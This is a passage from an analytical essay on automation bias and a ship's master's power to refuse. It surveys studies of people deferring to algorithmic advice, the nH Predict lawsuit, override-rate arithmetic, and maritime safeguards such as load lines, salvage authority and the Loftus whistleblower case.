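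In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

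Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors could consult a chatbot's advice on six written cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had put mistakes into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice and with and without a time limit. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct initial answer. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make those errors larger. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency.

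The effort required to override an algorithm also affects whether people do it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Some had to correct every error they flagged, while others only had to flag it. Those who had to make corrections were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A master faces a similar situation when a route is already in the voyage plan and changing it means reworking the plan. However, the extra work in the experiment was trivial by comparison, and participants did not have a boss watching them.

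A better tool can also make its user less careful, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, asked 181 professional recruiters to each assess 44 job applications with AI help. Those with the higher-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the lower-quality one, because they put in less effort.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested remedies that made 199 participants think before accepting an AI's advice about meals, such as having them decide before seeing the advice. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received the advice with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, which may be why few companies use them. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend similar steps for high-stakes decisions, along with a box where operators justify the decision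 in their own words. Asking for a reason whether operators accept or override the advice would avoid placing another burden only on those who refuse.

Holding people accountable can also help, depending on what they must account for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by following the aid or relying on it to warn them. A master who has to justify lost time is accountable for delay rather than for overall performance or accuracy, so the same benefit may not follow.

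### Courts, job centres and a parts retailer

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges changed how they set bail and released slightly more defendants before trial, but over the following years they returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose a little, so the judges were not necessarily wrong to go back.

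Kentucky's judges clearly felt able to depart from the tool, and they had a reason to be stricter than it was. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. A recommendation to be lenient made judges noticeably more lenient in borderline cases, which Albright attributes to the recommendation protecting them from blame if something went wrong.

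The error that others can see a master make is arriving late. If a program recommended the southern track, the master could cite the recommendation to justify losing a day, just as a master can cite a recommendation of the northern track to justify taking the risk.

In Poland, job centres began in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A computer calculated the profile from an interview, and the clerk could change it. According to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. The explanations included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. These would call for quite different remedies, and the percentage doesn't show which applied. It also wouldn't include cases where a clerk got the desired profile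 by entering a different answer.

Overrides sometimes make decisions worse. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer whose buyers could overrule a program that used sales data to recommend what to stock. On average, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But overrides raised profitability for newer products whose sales were still growing, for which the program had little sales data. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that when American bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better.

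The retailer's results suggest that a master's override is most valuable when the master knows something the program has no data on, which may include recent damage or an unusual cargo. A program with years of data on a ship probably estimates its fuel consumption better than the master does.

### Keeping patients to the forecast

None of these people had an explicit target for agreeing with the software, but staff at naviHealth, an American company that manages care after patients leave hospital, reportedly did. Its parent, UnitedHealth Group, sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the US public health insurance for older people. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar earlier patients to forecast, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a nursing home that provides daily rehabilitation.

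*Denied by AI*, a series by the health news outlet STAT, reported that naviHealth employees had to follow the forecasts almost exactly or risk dismissal. The company's overall target was to keep stays within 1% of their forecast length. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* attributes this finding to internal documents and says managers set the goal for clinical employees. Potter (2026), a critic of health insurers, dates the target to 2023 in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

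The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces the opening of STAT's first story, in which an algorithm estimated that an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, a different company, stopped paying on the 17th day. A 1% margin on the 16.6-day estimate is about four hours.

An overall target leaves more room for individual patients, but creates a trade-off between them. If a member of staff looks after 20 patients who are each forecast to stay 17 days, the total is 340 days and the margin for the whole group is 3.4 days. If one patient needs an extra week, the others have to leave a total of 3.6 days early to keep the group within that margin.

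A target like this also makes it hard to judge the tool's accuracy. If the forecast is 17 days and payment stops on day 17, the patient will often leave then, and the forecast will look accurate in the records. A manager who only compared forecasts with actual stays could conclude that staff never needed to override the tool. A target for low costs would also distort decisions, but it wouldn't make the forecasts look accurate.

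### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth has repeatedly called nH Predict a guide. Its fullest reply, in a lawsuit by patients and their families, is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which describes two groups of staff. About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays. They can approve further coverage but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that more care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. The company says that only these doctors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

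According to the same filing, coordinators use the forecast to help set the date for reviewing a patient's case, though the company says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. At the review, the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a doctor. Before May 2023, staff who reviewed nursing home admission requests also ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request to a medical director.

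STAT's report and the company's account of the doctors could both be true. A doctor might decide each case without looking at the forecast, while coordinators who feared missing their target referred cases sooner or approved fewer extra days. The software would then affect which patients reached the doctor and when, even if it never affected the doctor's decisions. Whether that happened depends on how the company judged its coordinators.

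The company argued that the plaintiffs had no right to find out. It said the measures used to assess coordinators couldn't show that doctors relied on the program, because coordinators can't deny care. It offered documents showing that doctors' pay didn't depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed about the coordinators in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026). She ordered the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such care. She also ordered it to produce records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict, but allowed it to withhold the source code and underlying data.

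### A lawsuit without a verdict

The families sued in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to Potter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide coverage, so the court can consider whether they did, but it will not decide whether each patient needed more care.

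In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and said the case would be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the judge gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied nearly all the allegations and pointed out that the court had not certified a class. No court has ruled on whether nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions.

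The "90% error rate" that often appears in posts about the case needs careful handling. Potter traces it to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but so are patients with determined families, and some patients with strong cases are too ill to try.

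The other statistic comes from an October 2024 Senate report, which the court cites for the finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and its software at the same time, so the rise could have come from stricter human review, the forecasts, targets or a mixture of these.

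### Why a low override rate proves little

As with masters, a low override rate among naviHealth's coordinators could mean that the recommendations are good or that people don't dare to reject bad ones. Simple arithmetic helps to separate these explanations. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the chance that a person notices a wrong one, and *a* the chance that someone who notices it overrides it. If nobody rejects good recommendations, the override rate is *q* × *d* × *a*.

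| | Wrong recommendations (*q*) | Noticed (*d*) | Overridden once noticed (*a*) | Override rate | Wrong recommendations followed, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, alert staff | 1% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Poor tool, inattentive staff | 10% | 10% | 100% | 1% | 9% |
| Poor tool, frightened staff | 10% | 100% | 10% | 1% | 9% |

All three workplaces report the same override rate. In the first, everything works. In the other two, staff follow nine bad recommendations out of every hundred, in one because they are inattentive and in the other because they are frightened. Training might help the inattentive staff but would not help the frightened ones, who already know what is wrong.

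A high override rate is no easier to interpret. It could mean that staff are catching a poor tool's mistakes, or that they are overruling a good tool because they dislike it, as the retailer's buyers may sometimes have done. The formula leaves out those unnecessary overrides, and in practice they would hide some of the problem. A workplace could have a respectable override rate even if its staff only ever rejected good advice about small things.

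The time people spend on each case sometimes shows whether they are reviewing it. Potter describes a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, which alleges that its doctors used a system to deny claims in batches at about one a second. If that is true, the speed is enough to show that the doctors weren't reviewing each claim, whatever their override rate. A long review is harder to interpret, because a worried person may spend an hour on a decision and still defer to the system.

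### Telling accuracy from fear

Planted errors are a good start. If a company inserts 100 recommendations that it knows to be wrong, the share that staff reject gives *d* × *a* directly, however good the tool usually is. The alert staff in the table would reject all 100, and the other two groups would reject about 10 each. Gaube and colleagues note that whether people detect errors depends partly on how easy the errors are to spot, so the planted ones should be about as hard to spot as the tool's real mistakes. They should also be rare, because people may become more suspicious than they would be at work if half the advice in an experiment is wrong.

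Researchers could separate inattention from fear by having staff confidentially record their own judgement of each planted error. The inattentive group would object to about 10 of the 100 errors, and the frightened group to all of them. This only works if staff believe their answers are confidential, which employees who fear their manager have reason to doubt.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and evidently used it. This is some of the most encouraging evidence about human oversight because the staff were doing their ordinary jobs, with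 real consequences.

Researchers can also change the penalty for overriding while keeping the tool the same. If a company removed its target for how often staff agree with the tool, staff who had been agreeing out of fear should override it more, while those who had been agreeing out of inattention would behave much as before. The naviHealth documents might allow this comparison if the target changed while the software stayed the same. That would be better evidence than the 2019 change, because the reviewers and the software arrived together then.

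A change in penalties may alter the kind of mistakes people make as well as the number. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) examines tennis umpires' calls before and after players could challenge them using the Hawk-Eye camera system. The umpires made fewer mistakes overall, but they also called more balls in, so more of their remaining mistakes were letting play continue when the ball was out. This happened because wrongly stopping a rally had become more embarrassing than wrongly letting it run. If a shipping company starts reviewing every detour, its masters may similarly make fewer pointless detours and more dangerous passages. The drop in detours will appear in the company's accounts long before the rise in dangerous passages does.

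At sea, a company could test the contract guarantee suggested earlier by giving it to masters on half its ships, chosen at random. If masters normally refuse a route on safety grounds on 1% of voyages, the company would need about 2,300 voyages with the guarantee and 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. The large bulk operator in Sofar's figures made 1,400 voyages in 2025, and at that rate the test would take more than three years. If fear were suppressing nine refusals out of ten, as in the last row of the table, removing it completely would raise the rate from 1% to 10%, and about 100 voyages in each group would be enough.

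Such an experiment would still need independent mariners to check whether the extra refusals were sensible, without knowing which ships had the guarantee.

### How far this applies to a master

The findings about noticing errors probably apply quite well to masters. A legal right to refuse doesn't help anyone spot a bad forecast, and even the most experienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions. Unlike the radiologists, a master will eventually be able to tell from the sea that a forecast was badly wrong, but by then the ship may be too close to the storm to avoid it.

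Masters usually have more time for each decision. A coordinator follows many patients and a clerk interviews people all day, but a master chooses an ocean route once every week or two and can spend an hour on it. Masters should therefore be better at checking a program's proposals than most of the people in these studies, unless they are exhausted or the program suggests small changes several times a day.

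The masters' own lives are also at risk. A master who accepts a dangerous route has to sail it, whereas a bad bail decision doesn't endanger the judge, and a care coordinator doesn't pay the patient's bills. In the refusal rule used earlier, this makes the master's own loss from an accident much larger, so one would expect masters who recognise a danger to act on it more often than frightened office staff do. But the personal risk only helps once the master recognises the danger. Michael Davidson apparently did not when he went to bed on *El Faro*, although he shared the danger with everyone else aboard.

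The difference in legal authority between clerks and masters may matter less than it appears to. Poland's clerks had a formal right to change the profile and used it once in 170 cases. A master's right is stronger, since the law forbids others to interfere with it, and masters belong to a profession that takes pride in command. Still, the clerks feared their supervisors, and some ships' officers told the Cardiff researchers something similar about their own offices. None of these studies varied the strength of legal protection, so they can't show how much difference it would make.

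Nobody seems to have documented a shipping company that punishes masters for missing a target for agreement with routing software, though suppliers do measure compliance. The nH Predict case suggests how tight such a target could become. On the 4,200-mile northern track in the earlier example, a margin of 1% would be 42 miles. The middle track was 150 miles longer and the southern one 300, so a master held to that margin on each voyage would miss the target by taking either. If the company averaged the margin over a year, a master who made ten such crossings could sail 420 extra miles in total, enough for one southern detour but not two.

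## Institutions that have backed a captain's refusal

A master held to a target like that would need protection, and shipping has tried several kinds since the 1870s. Some protections forbid the dangerous choice so nobody has to refuse it, while others compensate a captain whose company punishes him for speaking up.

### A line on the hull

The load line is a mark on a ship's side showing how deep the ship may lie in the water. An owner earns more by loading more cargo, but the deck then sits closer to the waves and the hull has less buoyancy to spare if water gets in.

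Nautilus Federation's *Plimsoll draws the line* reports that under Britain's Merchant Shipping Act of 1870, seafarers could be imprisoned for refusing to board an unseaworthy ship after signing on, which they often did before seeing the ship. Lloyd's Rule, a guideline dating from 1835, called for three inches of freeboard (the height of the deck above the water) for each foot of the ship's depth, but owners could ignore it. Lloyd's Register's *Plimsoll at 200* mentions a sailor's widow who told an inquiry that she had to step up from the deck into a rowing boat when she left her husband's ship.

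After a campaign by the politician Samuel Plimsoll, Parliament made a load line compulsory in the mid-1870s, but let owners decide where to put it. Independent authorities did not take over that decision until 1890.

In March 1876 Sir Charles Adderley, the minister responsible for shipping, gave Parliament some early results, according to Hansard, the record of its debates. Between November 1874 and February 1875, six steamers and 175 lives were lost in the Bay of Biscay. In the same four months a year later, after owners had begun marking the load line, two steamers and 26 lives were lost. Adderley thought the line had contributed to the improvement. But if eight steamer losses fall at random into two equally dangerous winters, the second winter will have two or fewer about 14% of the time, and the first winter may have been stormier. Owners could also put the line wherever they wanted.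 Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, says it is hard to quantify how many lives the load line has saved since then.

An earlier British limit on cargo may have done harm. Parliament restricted deck cargo in 1839, believing that it sank ships, and repealed the restriction in 1862. *Safety regulation at sea* (2000), a study of the timber trade, used data from 1850 to 1872 and concluded that the law had increased losses at sea. Ships without deck cargo may have sailed with smaller or less careful crews, or their owners may have found more dangerous ways to make up the lost income. A load line is harder to get around because it limits the total weight wherever the cargo goes. An owner can still try to recover the lost income by having the ship sail faster or through worse weather.

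The company that benefits from a loose wave limit in routing software usually chooses that limit, roughly as shipowners chose the position of the load line before 1890. An outside body could set a maximum for each type of ship, but this would be much harder than marking a hull. Anyone on the quay can see whether a load line is under water, but nobody can see in advance the waves a ship will meet, and how high is too high depends on the cargo, the speed and the angle at which the waves arrive.

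### Permission from Chicago

A master whose ship has lost steering needs a tug, which can be very expensive. Lloyd's Open Form, a standard salvage contract, lets the master hire one without first negotiating a price. If the salvor saves the ship, arbitrators decide the reward afterwards, usually in London. The master can accept the contract in a single radio call, but may hesitate to commit the owner to a bill of unknown size.

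The tanker *Amoco Cadiz* is the best-known case for letting the master accept without asking. On 16 March 1978 its steering failed off Brittany with about 230,000 tonnes of crude oil aboard. Lagadec, in *Major Technological Risk*, summarises a French Senate inquiry's reconstruction of the day:

| Time (GMT) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:45 am | The steering fails |
| 11:28 am | The tug *Pacific*, 13 miles away, offers Lloyd's Open Form; the tanker asks it to wait |
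| about 12:20 pm | The tug is within 400 metres of the tanker |
| 1:15 pm | The crews start preparing the tow |
| shortly after 2 pm | The tug begins to pull |
| 4:00 pm | The tanker accepts the contract after Chicago approves |
| 4:15 pm | The towing chain breaks |
| 8:55 pm | The tug connects a second tow |
| 9:04 pm | The tanker runs aground |

The master, Captain Bardari, wanted to consult the ship's owners in Chicago, where it was about 5:30 am when the tug made its offer. He took four and a half hours to accept. The delay probably didn't lose the ship, because the tug had started pulling two hours before that. The tow broke 15 minutes after he accepted, and reconnecting it took more than four and a half hours, in winds gusting up to force 10, with two injured sailors and several failed attempts to fire a line across.

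The argument over terms may have delayed preparations for the first tow by up to an hour after the tug arrived. It also soured relations between the captains. Bardari maintained that he only wanted an ordinary towing contract and that the tug's captain had changed the terms during the tow.

An early agreement might have helped more by bringing a second tug sooner. The *Simson* set course for the tanker at about 3 pm and arrived at 10:30 pm. If it had set course at 11:30 am and taken as long, it would have arrived at about 7 pm, two hours before the tanker ran aground. But the timetable doesn't show that the tug would have left earlier if a contract had been signed.

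*An Oil Spill and Its Aftermath*, from Resources, treats it as uncertain whether haggling wasted time. According to the 1984 news report *Oil company held to blame for 1978 tanker spill*, an American judge later found the owner's corporate group primarily at fault, but the grounds were the ship's design, operation, maintenance and repair, and the crew's training.

The 1989 Salvage Convention made explicit the master's authority to make a salvage contract on behalf of the shipowner and the cargo owners. A tug's captain can therefore rely on the master's word and start work at once, whatever the shipowner thinks of the price. *International Convention on Salvage, 1989*, a chapter in the textbook *International Maritime Conventions*, begins with a disaster.

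That power is stronger than a right to refuse an order, because an outsider can act on it before the office replies. The owner can still expect a call first, or ask afterwards why the master didn't wait for a cheaper tug.

### An invitation to protect the master's job

Twenty months after the *Amoco Cadiz* spill, governments agreed on IMO's *Resolution A.443(XI)* (1979). It invited them to make sure that owners, charterers and others did not constrain a master's decisions on safety and the marine environment, and to protect masters who had properly used their professional judgement from "unjustifiable dismissal or other unjustifiable action", with a right of appeal. They could provide this protection through national law, collective agreements or employment contracts.

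SOLAS regulation V/34-1 later made the part about interference binding, but it doesn't mention dismissal. IMO's *Resolution A.647(16)* (1989), a set of safety management guidelines, noted the earlier invitation but didn't make it a duty.

The 1979 phrase "other unjustifiable action" was well chosen because it could cover a company's decision not to offer a master another contract, which is how a company can remove someone on a fixed term without a dismissal. But the invitation to governments wasn't binding, and there seems to be no public record of which ones accepted it. Britain's offence of interfering with a master's discretion protects the master's decision but not the master's job. General employment law may help a master who loses a permanent post, though how much depends on the country.

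### Loftus v. Horizon Lines

The United States has a more specific law, the Seaman's Protection Act, which forbids employers to punish a seaman for reporting, or being about to report, a suspected safety violation to the Coast Guard or another federal agency. It also protects a seaman who refuses a duty out of a reasonable fear of serious injury, provided the seaman first asked the employer to correct the danger. Masters count as seamen. The Act applies to ships that fly the US flag or belong to US citizens, so it does not cover most of the world's merchant fleet.

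The leading case concerns John Loftus, who commanded the container ship *Horizon Trader* from 2007. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Loftus v. Horizon Lines, Inc* (2016) describes his long quarrel with the company over the ship's condition. In October 2011 Loftus told the Coast Guard and ABS, which inspected the ship on the Coast Guard's behalf, about repeated fires in power boxes and other faults. He said he had been asking the company for ten years to fix them. In August 2012 he sent managers a list of 13 more problems. Two vice-presidents flew out to the ship, and one of them immediately searched his refrigerator for alcohol. Loftus told them that if the company didn't contact the authorities, he would.

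On 6 March 2013, as a severe storm approached, Loftus sent men on deck to secure some rubbish bins. A heavy door swung open and badly injured the chief mate. By that night the ship was rolling to 50 degrees in 100-knot winds, and Loftus spent at least 36 hours on the bridge without sleep. Meanwhile a superintendent ashore kept telling him to collect urine samples from three crew members for drug tests. Loftus replied that he would not leave the bridge: "SAFETY OF THE SHIP FIRST." In all, the superintendent demanded drug and alcohol tests at least nine times.

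The ship arrived undamaged with all its cargo. In April Loftus wrote to the Coast Guard about the conflict between drug testing and a master's duty to the ship. At a meeting nine days later, the company's designated person accepted that only Loftus could have decided whether safety required ignoring the request. He also told Loftus to contact the company before going to regulators.

On 28 May Horizon removed Loftus from command. In its letter, the company blamed him for sending the crew out in weather "as bad as anyone had experienced in recent memory". It offered him work as a chief mate, one rank lower, and he turned it down.

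Horizon's stated reason for punishing this master was that he took too big a risk with his crew. Masters make so many decisions that they eventually get one wrong, so an employer who resents a master's caution can wait and punish him for a different mistake.

The judge rejected Horizon's explanation. The weather at the time of the accident was moderate, according to the ship's log, and four expert witnesses agreed that it wasn't bad. The storm came many hours later. Horizon had never before demoted a master to chief mate, and it had let a captain who broke its alcohol rules return to command after a suspension. A former superintendent testified that his boss had twice tried to fire Loftus in 2012 for reporting safety concerns.

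The Act's division of the burden of proof was important. Loftus only had to show that his reports contributed to his demotion, even if Horizon had other reasons. Horizon then had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have demoted him anyway. A similar rule would help the master in the Pacific example who goes south and gets no further contract, because the company would have to explain its decision.

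### Five years for an answer

Loftus complained in June 2013. Investigators dismissed his case in August 2014 because Horizon had won an earlier arbitration over the same events. He appealed, and in July 2016 the judge awarded him about $655,000 in back pay, $10,000 for emotional distress and $225,000 in punitive damages, plus interest and legal costs. The U.S. Department of Labor's review board upheld the decision in May 2018 (*Administrative Review Board Decisions*, 2018). By then the total was $1.1 million (gCaptain, 2018). Horizon had long since ended its East Coast operations, so Loftus couldn't go back to his old run.

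The earlier refusal rule gives a rough estimate of how much such a law might change a master's decision. Under that rule, a 10% chance of losing a $100,000 contract raised the master's threshold for refusing from a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 480. If the master expects a 50% chance of recovering the full amount, the expected loss falls from $10,000 to $5,000, but the threshold falls only to about 1 in 900. A five-year wait for the money would make that reduction even smaller.

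The ruling rests on what Loftus reported, and the judge didn't have to decide whether the Act protected his refusal to leave the bridge. Horizon argued that Loftus had only asked the authorities questions. That argument had worked in an earlier case, where a skipper asked the Coast Guard whether a limit on working hours still applied but didn't name his employer or request any action. The court decided that he had made an inquiry, not a report, so he had no protection when he lost his job. Loftus won on this point because he had pressed the Coast Guard to act. A master who took the southern track and reported nothing would have to rely on the Act's separate rule on refusing dangerous duties.

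American truck drivers can refuse at an earlier stage. Under rulings cited by the U.S. Department of Labor, a driver may turn down a trip that he or she reasonably believes would break a safety rule. This includes a trip that starts within the legal driving hours but is scheduled to run past them. The equivalent at sea would be a master who, while still in port, refuses an arrival time that would leave the crew too little rest.

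Few seafarers use the Act. The U.S. Department of Labor lists 31 cases that have reached its judges since 2012. Ten ended in settlements, which may or may not have favored the seafarers, and judges made awards in three. In *A Landmark Seaman's Protection Act Development*, Goetsch (2023), who was Loftus's lawyer, blames the low use on company policies that forbid crews to approach the Coast Guard directly. A case against Maersk Line Limited gives his view some support. The U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor finds Maersk Line Limited retaliated against seaman* (2023) reports that investigators found the company had illegally suspended and fired a seaman who went to the Coast Guard. They ordered it to reinstate him, pay more than $700,000, and drop its rule that employees must report internally first. gCaptain reported that Maersk disagreed and planned to appeal. The department's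 list shows no judge's decision in that case.

### Saying no before the charter

An owner can spare the master an argument by rejecting a bad schedule ashore. The Nautical Institute recommends assessing the risks before each charter, including whether the ship has enough time. This assessment is the owner's last chance to turn down an unsuitable voyage without commercial consequences.

A charterer might want the ship across the North Pacific within 14 days. At 13 knots, the 4,200-mile northern track in the earlier example takes about 13.5 days, and the 4,500-mile southern one takes 14.4. If the owner agrees to 14 days, the master can arrive on time only by going north. An extra day may cost nothing if the owner asks for it before signing, but if the owner doesn't, the master has to deal with the shortage at sea.

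For this kind of case, the Institute's checklist covers whether the company's procedures allow for bad weather, whether the crew will have time to prepare the holds, and whether the ship needs extra people to keep within the limits on working hours. The Institute also wants written procedures to state how long each job should take. If the company's manual allows 18 hours for cleaning a hold and the charterer offers ten, the master can then cite the manual.

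These checks fail when the voyage is so profitable that the owner or the commercial department accepts it anyway. The Institute recommends that whoever takes a risk should answer for the consequences, and that the safety management system should cover the commercial and finance departments as well as the ship.

Bonuses can undermine all of this. The Institute objects to paying people for finishing sooner or with fewer people, because it encourages them to cut corners. A superintendent whose bonus depends on running costs may buy cheaper parts, which leaves the crew with more repairs.

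Ports put pressure on ships too. A waiting ship that asks for more time to prepare may lose its berth to another ship. Sampson and colleagues recommended that companies encourage crews to report being rushed by ports, and that companies complain to those ports. Complaining is easier for a company with 50 ships than for a master who has to deal with the same harbour officials next month.

### The designated person's divided loyalties

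If a bad order gets past these checks, the master can turn to the designated person ashore, but that person may also run operations. Some designated persons look after more ships than they can follow, or hear too little from the ships. Others have access to top management but don't use it. The Institute recommends that designated persons have a separate reporting line to top management, enough staff, and experience at sea as a senior officer.

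The known cases involving designated persons are discouraging. On *El Faro*'s last voyage, the designated person was away and had not handed over the job. One of CHIRP's reports describes a crew who believed their designated person was hiding illegal pollution. At Horizon, a designated person confirmed that when Loftus went to the agencies, "it did not always bode well shore side". But when a designated person persuades a manager to relax a schedule, nobody has a reason to investigate, so failures are much easier to find than successes.

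Writing to the designated person can still be worthwhile. In the case of the ship with two damaged anchors, CHIRP pointed out that hiding the damage from the port could invalidate the insurance and expose the company to prosecution. A master who puts this in writing gives the company a financial reason to pay for the tug escort.

It is hard to tell whether the ISM Code has made ships safer overall. A rise in reported incidents could result from more danger or less fear of reporting, and ships and navigation equipment improved over the same years. The Code became mandatory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in 1998 and for most other cargo ships in 2002, so researchers could compare changes in the two groups' accident rates between those dates. Even a clear difference wouldn't show whether masters had become freer to refuse or companies had improved their maintenance.

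### Inspectors with the power to detain

Government inspectors from the country where a ship is registered can stop it from sailing, and under port state control so can inspectors from any country whose port it visits. Loftus's case is unusually direct evidence that inspectors can help a master. After his 2011 report, the Coast Guard visited the *Horizon Trader* in Jacksonville and San Juan and condemned a substantial amount of equipment. Horizon had to take the hazardous power boxes out of service. After his 2012 complaint, ABS gave the company 30 days to correct other faults.

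Within months, the inspectors achieved what Loftus said he had requested without success for ten years. But the ship was American, and the company was on probation for pollution offences for part of that time, so it had strong reasons to cooperate. The reports also contributed to Loftus losing his command.

Inspectors are much less useful for decisions at sea. They can test a valve in port, but they can't judge in advance how close a ship should pass to next week's storm. When Loftus asked the Coast Guard about drug tests in heavy weather, an inspector who was himself a master sympathised but told him that the company decided how to meet the rules, and that the Coast Guard could step in only if the company broke one.

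Confidential reporting programmes such as CHIRP can take up a wider range of complaints, including pressure that breaks no rule, but they can't detain a ship. Their confidentiality is also limited in practice, because on a ship with a crew of 20, a manager who hears that somebody objected to a route can probably guess who it was.

### Two signatures for a flight

At US airlines, the captain and a dispatcher, a licensed specialist on the ground, share responsibility for planning each scheduled flight. Both must sign the release, and federal rules allow them to sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The dispatcher then has to monitor the flight and pass on safety information. If either decides the flight can't continue safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel it or change the plan. In an emergency, the captain can depart from the rules as far as safety requires.

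In Baum and Laux's terms, the captain and the dispatcher are both gates, because the aircraft stays on the ground if either of them won't sign. The dispatcher is also legally responsible and can lose a licence. A shipping company's operator who emails waypoints to a master normally holds no comparable licence.

The danger on *El Faro* was a confident master whose officers couldn't overrule him. A maritime dispatcher might have helped, because someone ashore with a duty to follow the hurricane would have had current advisories and the standing to challenge his plan.

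Having a dispatcher check a flight as well as the captain helps less if both tend to miss the same dangers. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous flights. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of those flights get past both. If half of each person's mistakes come from a faulty forecast they both use, about 5% do. They also work for the same airline, so pressure to keep to the schedule may affect them both.

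If ships copied this arrangement and a master needed a second signature for a detour, the requirement would hinder the safer choice and would probably breach V/34-1. A better rule would require both signatures for the riskier choice, such as leaving port before a storm or passing within a set distance of one, and let either person choose the safer course alone.

US airlines have an excellent safety record, but it also reflects better aircraft, training and air traffic control. Many small charter operators don't have to use licensed dispatchers. They have more accidents, but they also fly smaller aircraft into less well-equipped airports. Comparing the two groups therefore wouldn't show how much dispatchers contribute to safety.

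### Ranking the evidence

| Rank | Protection | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load line fixed by independent authorities | It directly limits overloading, and anyone can check it; the early casualty figures are thin | Owners can take other risks instead |
| 2 | Outside inspection of equipment | Inspectors condemned dangerous equipment after Loftus's reports | Does little for decisions at sea |
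| 3 | Job protection under US law | Loftus won, and a review board upheld the award | Took nearly five years; covers few of the world's ships |
| 4 | Agreement between captain and dispatcher | Long use by airlines with a good safety record | Its own effect is unknown |
| 5 | Master's authority to accept salvage | A disaster in which waiting for approval may have cost time | The owner may still expect a call first |
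| 6 | Owner's checks and the designated person | Practitioners' advice; the documented cases are mostly failures | Both depend on people with commercial duties |
| 7 | The 1979 request to protect masters from dismissal | No documented effect | Governments could ignore it |

Ranking the load line first is a judgement. The statistical evidence for it is weaker than the documents in the Loftus case, but it works by a simple physical mechanism, and 162 states now belong to the load line convention. Someone who trusts only documented cases would rank inspection first. The order of the fourth, fifth and sixth is also debatable, because nobody has measured how much any of them changes what captains do.

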